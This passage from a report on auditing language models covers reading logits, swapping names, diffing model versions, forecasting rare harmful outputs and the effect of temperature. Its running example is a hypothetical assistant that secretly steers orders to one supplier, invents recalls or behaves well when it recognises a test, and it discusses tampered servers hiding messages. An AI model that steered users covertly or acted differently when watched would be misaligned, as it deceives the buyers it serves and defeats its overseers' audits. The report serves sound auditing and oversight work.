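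Reading the model's probabilities directly has a larger advantage over sampling when a token is rare. Suppose an answer has reached "Birch's parts were", and the model gives "recalled" a probability of one in a million. An auditor drawing samples from that point would need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing the word once. A single forward pass gives the word's probability along with those of the likely words.

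Samples also leave the size of a strong preference unclear. In the skincare experiment described earlier, *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the real brand won all 670 trials against invented rivals. That puts the rivals' combined chance of winning a trial below about 0.45%, but it could be one in 300 or one in three million.

Probabilities can also reveal a bias that doesn't appear in the output. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audits models that choose from a fixed list and give a probability for each option, instead of writing text. On questions about social groups where the context didn't settle the answer, a commercial model called Jev correctly declined to answer 99.5% of the time, but the probability it gave to the other options still favoured the stereotype. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev gave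 0.64 to "can't answer", 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. For the five other models with a similar design, the probabilities showed no more bias than the choices did.

### Swapping the names

A probability of 0.55 suggests steering only if an honest assistant would have given a different one. When nobody has specified the honest probability, the auditor can look for it by changing the question in ways that should cancel out. If the catalogue has two equally good entries, X and Y, the auditor writes four versions of the question, swapping the suppliers' names and their order. The figures below are invented.

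| Alder's position | Alder's entry | Lead of Alder's logit | Alder's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| First | Y | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Second | X | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Second | Y | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Alder's average logit lead is 0.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55. This average is the effect of Alder's name. Coming first adds 0.5 to a supplier's logit lead and coming second subtracts 0.5, so the order matters more than the name. An auditor who had tried only the first version would have attributed all of the 0.69 to the name.

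Averaging a model's probabilities over both orders of a pair can hide a position bias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, said yes to nearly every pair, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. These average to an apparently neutral 0.50. For gpt-oss-20B, another open model, the probabilities were 0.83 and 0.81, so its preference had little to do with position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) likewise cautions that a result near 50/50 may reflect either indifference or a position habit. An auditor should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

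In the test with a list of answers, swapping the positions of two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the topic. Repeating the audit with the questions shuffled changed only 0.52% of the matched decisions, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the effect.

A preference for Alder that follows its name when the names are swapped may still be innocent. The model may honestly favour Alder because it has read that Alder delivers on time, and swapping names can't distinguish this from a hidden goal. The auditor could replace both suppliers with invented ones, but this would remove any steering towards Alder along with the effect of its reputation.

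The name may also be more familiar to the model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared the preferences of models used as judges with how predictable each answer was to them. The judges tended slightly to favour more predictable text, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude, but this did not explain all of their preference for one language over another. Spelling matters too, because "Alder" might be one token and "Alder Ltd" three. To measure preferences between brands, Parikh scored each brand by adding the log-probabilities of all the tokens in its name and combining its common spellings.

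### Comparing versions of a model

Auditors can find when a tilt appeared by testing earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. To find when the brand preferences described earlier shifted, Parikh gave successive checkpoints the same short list of brands in both orders, started each reply with "I'd pick", and read the probability of each brand.

Knowing when a tilt appeared doesn't show what caused it. The picks of one of Parikh's models shifted 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends during a training stage that used answers rated by GPT-4o. The model may have picked up GPT-4o's preferences without having any goal of its own. The timing can also be uncertain. For one of the three models, the change appeared at a later stage in sampled answers than in the log-probabilities.

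Comparing the assistant with another company's model can miss a tilt, because both models may share it. Parikh asked 102 models to recommend a brand and then pick one. In 26 of 42 product categories, the most common pick differed from the brand that models gave most often when simply asked to name one. Models from every major laboratory showed this kind of switch. An auditor who used one of these models as the standard for another could find no difference and wrongly conclude that neither had a preference.

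These comparisons assume that the auditor already suspects Alder. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a search that needs no suspect:

1. Run a model and its earlier version over the same ordinary text, such as random web pages.
2. At each position, subtract the earlier version's logits from the later version's, and note the tokens that rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears among the largest rises.

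A model trained to prefer Alder might slightly raise the name's probability in thousands of places that have nothing to do with purchasing. Each increase might never affect the output, but the count adds them all up. On models with deliberately implanted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases. It requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens. It also picks up harmless traces of training, such as a group made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

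Another method exaggerates the difference between versions until it shows in the text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, samples from adjusted logits:

z(amplified) = z(after) + α × (z(after) − z(before))

Here α sets the amount of amplification. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question from about one in 10,000 to one in 30. Amplification makes a rare behaviour much easier to find, but the auditor has to measure its real frequency some other way.

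Neither method distinguishes a malicious change from an ordinary one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticises earlier comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base for failing to isolate the unusual differences that auditors are looking for.

### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

The auditor can also keep the model and suppliers the same and change an irrelevant detail, such as the buyer's name or the size of the contract. This helps find a model that steers only the most valuable orders. If Alder's probability is 0.50 for small orders and 0.95 for the largest contract, one reading at each size shows the jump, whereas the count of orders going to Alder would barely change.

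Ordinary models respond to many details that shouldn't matter. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* found that translating its dilemmas into English shifted the models' measured preferences by about 0.20 on average. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated positive words more with the company that made them than with its rivals. The preference reversed completely when the researchers told a model that another company had made it. An auditor who tested only one of these changes might mistake it for a hidden trigger.

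A fairer test would first measure how far Alder's probability moves under a few dozen changes that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a different greeting or date. If these changes move it by up to 0.05, a shift of 0.03 for large contracts is not evidence of steering. Even a large shift may have a good explanation, since Alder might have more capacity to fill a big order.

A misaligned model might also recognise an artificial question and behave well. Recomputing the probabilities for real logged conversations avoids this risk, because the model has already answered those. The swapped versions are new questions, so the auditor should keep them as close to the originals as possible.

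### Forecasting rare behaviour

An invented recall could be rare because only a few questions prompt one, or because many questions each have a small chance of prompting one. Researchers have worked on both cases.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token in response to random prompts. They used three very small models that always chose the top-scoring token. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of the target token.

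The best methods used importance sampling. They searched for prompts that made the token likely, then gave each success less weight the more the search had favoured its prompt. A second approach fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity or logits and extrapolated to extreme values. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because importance sampling depends on finding examples, and the search would find none if a model misbehaved only on a trigger as hard to guess as a password.

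In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) moved to larger models and whole sentences. They measured each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the question produces a given behaviour, and used the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value in a large deployment.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 questions for invented recalls. The chance of one is 10⁻⁸ for a question at the top 1% mark and 10⁻⁶ at the top 0.1% mark, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in questions, to 4.5 at one question in 10,000, 3.4 at one in 100,000 and 2.5 at one in a million. The riskiest of a million questions would then have about a 1 in 340 chance of producing an invented recall, although the riskiest of the 1,000 tested had a chance of only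 about one in a million.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make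 a model look safer than it is.

In a second experiment, which came closer to misalignment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of background instructions and measured how likely each was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small test had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. That was not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

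The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Like the rule of three, they also assume that later questions resemble the tested ones.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour without access to logits. Its method, RARETRAP, generates prompts from a fixed formula and works towards the rare outcome in stages. For example, the paper estimates the chance that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens in reply. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts produced more than 878 tokens. The method generated new prompts similar to those, and a tenth of the resulting set passed 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the next set passed 8,118, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts. The estimate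 for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

The estimates for ten open models ranged from about 0.1% to 100% with prompts built by the same formula. They also depended heavily on that formula. One model's rate fell from 54.5% to 0.9% when Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, so they warn against reading any of the figures as a rate in normal use. The tests covered only excessive length and repetition, which increase by degrees that the method can follow. Intermediate steps toward an invented recall are harder to define.

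### One act in many wordings

A single forward pass can give the probability of any exact sentence, however rare, but a model can make the same false claim in many ways. Suppose one sentence about a recall at Birch has a probability of one in a billion. If 100,000 other sentences make the same claim and are about as likely, the chance that the model makes the claim is about one in 10,000. An auditor who checked only the first sentence would underestimate that chance by a factor of 100,000.

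Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the whole sum. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample k answers from the altered version, and compute

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge (another model) classifies answer x as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and q(x) is the altered model's. Suppose 300 of 500 answers from an altered assistant contain an invented recall, and the ratio p/q averages 1/3,000 for those 300. The original assistant would then invent a recall in about one answer in 5,000, counting any wording the judge detects.

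In tests on small open models, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. A single try often didn't reveal the risk. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful top-choice answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

The chance of a harmful answer can also depend on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent variations of each request, and the chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one model, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low probability on the auditor's wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability will be low on a buyer's wording.

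Importance sampling also depends on how closely the altered model's bad answers resemble the original's. To test this, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, first drew 50 million short responses from a small, unaltered model to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total, and labelled seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing. This gave them 21 tasks with known probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten.

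They then compared ways of deliberately producing these rare responses. Instructing the model or altering its activity took little compute, but these methods improved little after about 100,000 model runs, and their responses remained unlike the genuine ones. On one swearing task, the model's genuine rare responses were readable explanations of an idiom, while an altered version produced near-gibberish containing a swear word. Training the model on genuine examples worked better after about a million runs, but collecting those examples requires the mass sampling that an auditor wants to avoid.

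No method that Xun and colleagues tried produced realistic examples with little compute. The methods that produced more realistic examples also estimated probabilities more accurately, so an auditor shouldn't put much trust in an estimate based on unrealistic ones. The evidence for estimates that use little compute comes mostly from small models. Invented recalls would also be harder to recognise than swearing.

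### Certainty after a long chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so Alder is the better choice", the model may then give Alder a probability of 0.999, whether or not it has a hidden preference. The choice was uncertain earlier, while the model was still reasoning, and may have depended on whether it mentioned Alder's warranty or Birch's lower return rate.

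The probability that matters is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(Alder) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(Alder | r)

Here r is one complete chain of reasoning. If 60% of chains lead to Alder and 40% to Birch, nearly every final probability reading will be close to 1 or 0. The auditor therefore has to sample many chains and count where they end, which takes about as many samples as counting orders. The formula used by Angell and colleagues can in principle cover the reasoning and the answer together, but they haven't tested it on reasoning models.

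Turning the reasoning off would make the final probability easier to read, but the model can favour different answers without it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B whether people in 3,000 everyday dilemmas had done the right thing. Its answer was yes 93.3% of the time with reasoning and 1.6% without. An auditor who tested the supplier question only without reasoning could therefore clear a model that favours Alder when used with reasoning, or accuse one that does not.

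The auditor can instead read the probabilities along the chain and find the points where a different word would have changed the conclusion. Restarting the model from those points shows how each choice affected Alder's chances. This takes many runs for each answer, so it suits an investigation of one large contract better than routine monitoring.

### The cost of access

Storing every logit takes 50 megabytes for a 500-token answer and 50 terabytes for a million such answers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per logit. Keeping only the top few values at each position saves nearly all of that space and would still show a choice between Alder and Birch, but would lose the one-in-a-million word. A provider that keeps the model, the prompts and the answers can instead recompute the logits when an auditor asks for them, though this has the same privacy problem as replay.

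Logits can also reveal what a model learned in training. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's logits with those of its base model and amplifies the difference while generating text. The method recovered facts that researchers had implanted during training, including exact names and numbers, without access to the weights. An auditor could use it to discover that somebody had trained the assistant to favour Alder, but an outsider could also use it to extract confidential prices from an assistant trained on the firm's contracts.

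Published probabilities would also make the model easier to copy. One set of probabilities can show an imitator that the model is split 55/45 between two words, which would take many samples to learn from text alone. Complete logits reveal part of the model itself. Each logit is an inner product of two lists of a few thousand numbers, one for the context and one for the token. With slightly more complete sets of logits than there are numbers in each list, an imitator could in principle work out the length of the lists and the token lists themselves, up to a change of coordinates.

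Outside auditors can run an open model themselves and read all its probabilities, but they can usually see less of a closed model. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities of answer options. Jev does return them, but only to two decimal places. That would reveal a 55% tilt, but a probability of one in a million would appear as zero.

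A provider could limit these risks by giving full access only to a trusted auditor, or by answering only narrow questions, such as how much higher Alder's logit is than Birch's for a given prompt. Narrow answers reveal much less about the model, but the auditor has to know which names to ask about. The auditor also has to trust the provider's figures unless someone independent can recompute a sample of them.

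## Running models at low temperature

Auditors usually calculate probabilities from a model's logits at temperature 1. If the provider runs the model at a lower temperature, the same logits give very unlikely tokens almost no chance of being sampled, and a slight lean towards Alder becomes a strong one.

### Effects on tilts and rare acts

If Alder's logit is 0.2 higher than Birch's, Alder's probability at temperature T is

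p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 / T))

The table shows this tilt at several temperatures. The third column gives the number of independent choices needed to distinguish the tilt from an even split, with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power. The last column shows how temperature changes the probability of a token that has a one in 1,000 chance at temperature 1, when a single other token has all the remaining probability.

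| Temperature | Alder's share | Choices needed to detect the tilt | Chance of the rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 330 | 1 in a million |
| 0.2 | 73% | 60 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 | 88% | 20 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 0 | 100% | 7 | none |

In the earlier example, the assistant invented about two recalls a day. If each depended on one such token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut the rate to about one every 500 days.

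However, lowering the temperature can make a rare harmful act common, because temperature applies to each token and the act may take many tokens. Suppose a model invents a recall only if it makes ten two-way choices in a particular way. If both options are equally likely at each choice, it invents the recall in about 0.1% of answers at any temperature above zero. If the option leading to the recall has a logit 0.2 higher at each choice, the rate is about 0.25% at temperature 1, 28% at 0.1 and 100% at zero.

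An act can also be rare because few questions lead to it. If one question in 1,000 makes the model very likely to invent a recall, a low temperature makes the model almost certain to invent one when asked that question, but doesn't change how often buyers ask it.

Greedy decoding would probably still prevent most one-off accidents. In Angell and colleagues' tests, a model's top-choice answer was rarely harmful, but most of the same requests produced a harmful answer when randomly sampled enough times.

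### A stronger bias with fewer excuses

At temperature 1, a buyer who repeats the supplier question will soon see both names, so either answer looks like chance. At 0.1, nearly nine in ten answers name Alder, and at zero they all do, except in rare cases when rounding errors reverse a near-tie. Nobody can then plausibly attribute the pattern to random sampling. At zero, an investigator can also reproduce the recommendation at will and test a reworded question with one run instead of hundreds.

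The investigator still wouldn't know the reason for the lean, because a low temperature also magnifies innocent ones. A logit lead of 0.125, one rounding step in the earlier example, gives Alder 53% at temperature 1 and 78% at temperature 0.1. At temperature zero, an honest model whose two logits differ at all names the same supplier every time it gets the same question. So an even split is no longer the right baseline, and choosing Alder every time on one question isn't evidence of a hidden goal.

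Lowering the temperature can even hide a bias. In the earlier name-swapping example, Alder had the higher logit in the two versions that listed it first and the lower logit in the other two. Its average share is 55% at temperature 1 but exactly 50% at zero. At zero, the stronger preference for the first position hides the effect of the name, which is still present in the logits. An auditor who has a choice should measure the size of a bias at temperature 1 or from the logits, and use temperature zero to reproduce individual answers.

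Temperature may also affect real models less than it affects a two-way choice with a small gap. GPT-3.5's bias changed little with temperature in Blankenstein and colleagues' tests, probably because many of its preferences were already strong.

Low temperature is more useful against a tampered server than against a misaligned model. At temperature zero, an auditor with the model's weights can check the served text without a seed. A misaligned model would pass the same check, since it only has to make the answer it is steering toward its top choice.

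### Training can lower entropy too

A model can become less random without any change to its temperature. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded choices more likely, so the model samples the alternatives less often. Alternatives that work then have fewer chances to be rewarded, and the choices already rewarded gain still more probability. Researchers call this entropy collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that policy entropy often drops rapidly during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on an automatic check of the answer, and that the drop makes training less effective.

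*What Broke & Why* (2026) recorded an entropy collapse while training an agent to search for information. The agent's policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is common, the entropy of a 500-token response would fall from about 136 bits to about 50. The same series of runs included the opposite failure, an entropy "explosion", in which a model keeps exploring but becomes incoherent.

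*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified three influences on how entropy changes in RLVR:

- the clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can move the model
- the number of updates that use answers from an older version of the model
- the variety of the training data

The study traced the collapse mainly to tokens in answers that did better than expected, since training raises their probability. It proposes adjusting the weight of those tokens as training goes on. It also found that more severe collapse is correlated with worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

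*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents a method that orders training questions from those where the model's answers differ least in meaning to those where they differ most. The method also limits changes to the low-entropy tokens most likely to collapse. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes methods that encourage answers the model has rarely given. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), earlier researchers found that training only on high-entropy tokens improves performance more efficiently, especially in larger models. This suggests that much of what a model learns about reasoning concerns the few points where several next tokens are plausible.

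This research aims to improve models' reasoning, but it is also relevant to steering. When a model's entropy has collapsed, a tampered server can hide less of a message in its text. This does little to protect a single decision, because the remaining 50 bits far exceed the one bit needed to choose between two suppliers, and a few tokens can still have high entropy even when the average is low. Training that preserves entropy restores some of the server's capacity to hide messages.

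Collapse could also strengthen a lean that nobody intended. If Alder and Birch earn the same reward, a chance run of rewarded answers naming Alder might start the same feedback loop. The lean would then be in the weights, and an auditor reading the logits at temperature 1 might find a probability of 0.95 for Alder instead of 0.55. Because collapse is linked with poor calibration, such a high probability wouldn't show that the model had good reasons to prefer Alder.

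### Accuracy and long reasoning

A provider could use low temperature for everything if it had no drawbacks. The measured drawbacks vary with the task, particularly with how much the model writes before it answers.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found low temperatures preferable overall. It tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at 11 evenly spaced temperatures from 0 to 1, plus 0.05. Temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models from Google. The other four did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning first, and one of them lost 12 percentage points by temperature 1. For its remaining tests, the study set the temperature to zero when models answered without reasoning and kept the default, usually about 1, when they reasoned first.

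During long reasoning, a model at low temperature can also get stuck repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperature, and looping decreased as the temperature rose.

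| Comparison at low temperature | More looping | Less looping |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76% (1.5 billion parameters) | 37% (32 billion) |
| A small model and the larger one that taught it | 30% (OpenThinker3-1.5B) | 4% (QwQ-32B) |
| Hard and easy problems for OpenThinker3-1.5B | 51% (hard) | 13% (easy) |

The arithmetic behind the supplier tilt also partly explains why models loop at low temperature. Suppose a model learns from reasoning examples that take the correct next step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it gives each one 14%, so returning to the start becomes the most likely single move. At temperature 1 the model still moves forward 70% of the time, though often along the wrong path. At temperature 0 it returns to the start every time. Pipis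 and colleagues produced such loops in small models that they trained to find paths through a network.

The researchers also demonstrated a second cause, which is even closer to the supplier example. When several next steps were about equally good, small errors in learning made the model slightly favour a few of them. The errors were similar each time the same kind of decision came up, so at low temperature the model kept making the same choice, even though it had no agenda. The controlled evidence comes from the small models, although the researchers saw similar patterns in the reasoning of a real one.

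A higher temperature reduces the loops but doesn't correct the errors behind them. At high temperature, the small OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

Compressing a model may make the problem worse. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of temperature on Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight.

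| Measurement | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Answers with loops | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| Answers that ran to the length limit | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 |

Here the higher temperature made answers more accurate and about 29% shorter, so a provider using temperature zero would have paid more for longer, less accurate answers. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed the same way, got only 16% to 17% right at either temperature, and almost all of its answers looped or reached the length limit.

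Raising the temperature can make reasoning less accurate. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) raised the temperature of four models to about 2. Their responses became much less repetitive, but accuracy fell substantially for all but one model. Three of the four also kept a large share of their answers unchanged, so the extra variety was mostly in the wording.

These results support low temperature for short answers with one correct solution and a moderate temperature for long reasoning. It is less clear how much low temperature harms current commercial models, because the loop measurements come from open models, and larger models looped less. In its *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, Google strongly recommends keeping the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause "looping, or degraded performance".

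### Fewer different answers

Some methods need a model to answer the same question in several different ways. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers repeatedly and the most common answer is used. In best-of-n sampling, a separate scorer picks the best of several answers. At temperature zero, the answers are nearly identical, so both methods use extra compute for almost no benefit.

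The loss depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. For a one-word answer, greedy decoding gives the word that would win a very large vote at temperature 1. With a long chain of reasoning, greedy decoding follows a single path, which may end in an answer that most other paths would not reach. For example, 60% of chains sampled at temperature 1 could lead to Birch while the greedy chain leads to Alder. A vote among sampled chains would usually choose Birch, but the firm would see only Alder at temperature zero.

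Joshi and colleagues' results with reworded questions suggest that voting is worthwhile. Their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of voting from the benefit of randomness, but in practice voting requires randomness.

Creative work loses variety more directly, as when the cat names all became versions of "Sir Whiskerflame" at temperature 0.2. Low temperature also makes it harder for investigators to estimate how often a model would repeat an action. Anthropic could make such estimates by restarting sessions in which Claude had acted destructively. A restart at temperature zero shows only one continuation, with no sign of how close the model came to choosing another. Investigators would need the logits or permission to raise the temperature to find that out.

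### Who can still set the temperature

Developers who use the largest companies' models could once choose their own temperature. On many of the newer models, they no longer can.

| Company | Models | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6 | it takes effect |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | the request fails |
| Anthropic | Haiku 5.5 | the request can fail |
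| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | unsupported |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | supported only with reasoning turned off |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | the service ignores it |

Anthropic treats top-p and top-k the same way as temperature, and in August 2026 it dropped all three settings from the main functions of its Python SDK. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, accepts a temperature for Sonnet 5 but silently ignores it, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An auditor who requested temperature zero through OpenRouter could mistake ordinary sampling for a fault or tampering.

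OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers that whenever reasoning is on, they should remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so outside auditors of those models can't lower the temperature to reduce randomness or see the probabilities from which tokens were sampled.

Google says its change applies to all future Gemini models, and later generations will reject requests containing these settings instead of ignoring them. By that rule, the change also covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released for general use on 13 October. Google suggests giving the model explicit written rules instead. Its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model since replaced by 3.8 Flash, recommends setting the amount of reasoning and fixing the output format. These measures can make answers more consistent, but their effect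 on the probabilities is unknown, whereas the effect of a temperature setting can be calculated from a formula.

That formula gives outsiders an inexpensive way to tell a skewed model from a tampered server without access to weights or logits, provided the service has a working temperature setting. Suppose a service names Alder in 60% of one-word answers at temperature 1. If the skew comes from the model's logits, Alder's share should rise to 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. If the model is evenly split and a dishonest server changes one Birch answer in five to Alder, the share stays at 60% at all three temperatures. The check wouldn't work if the model reasoned before answering, and a dishonest server could treat requests with unusual settings differently.

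If every customer of a model gets the same fixed sampling settings, an auditor doesn't have to allow for the many legitimate configurations that made honest providers hard to tell from dishonest ones. But the provider has to disclose the settings and announce any change. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced in its *Release Notes* that it had lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors in using tools. Customers who preferred the old value could restore it, which they can't do on a model that rejects the setting.

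The provider can still run its own model at any temperature, and so can anyone who runs an open model. For the closed models in the table that reject or ignore the setting, only the provider can use low temperature as a safeguard, and the provider is the company that an outside auditor may want to check.

### Low temperature for consequential actions only

A provider could sample normally while a model reasons or writes prose, and lower the temperature only when the model issues a command, sends a payment or names a supplier. This would keep the variety that helps with long reasoning while removing unlikely tokens where they could do the most damage. Agents usually issue commands in a fixed format, so the sampler could detect when one begins.

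The experiments described above don't test this arrangement, because each used a single temperature for the whole response. The engineering study comes closest, since it used temperature zero without reasoning and the default temperature with reasoning. But it varied the temperature only between models and modes, and it measured accuracy on engineering tasks rather than harmful actions.

Lowering the temperature would probably work best where one action is clearly right and the alternatives are very unlikely. If a coding agent assigns 99.9% probability to a command that saves a file and 0.1% to one that deletes it, using a temperature of 0.5 for that choice would reduce accidental deletions from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

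Lowering the temperature only for the supplier's name would hardly change the outcome after a long chain of reasoning, because the reasoning has usually settled on a supplier by then. The random draws that affected the choice came earlier, at ordinary temperature. If a misaligned model had steered its reasoning towards Alder, lowering the temperature at the end would make it even more likely to name Alder.

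Low temperature would be harmful when a model chooses between two equally good suppliers without reasoning first, because each time it was asked the same question, it would give the order to the supplier whose name had the slightly higher logit. Blankenstein and colleagues' approach, in which ordinary code makes the final pick, suits this case better.

A developer could try the mixed arrangement today on a model that still accepts a temperature setting. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra could reason about the bids in one request, then turn its conclusion into an order in a second request with reasoning turned off and the temperature at zero. This would protect only against a slip in the second step, so someone would still have to examine the reasoning from the first.
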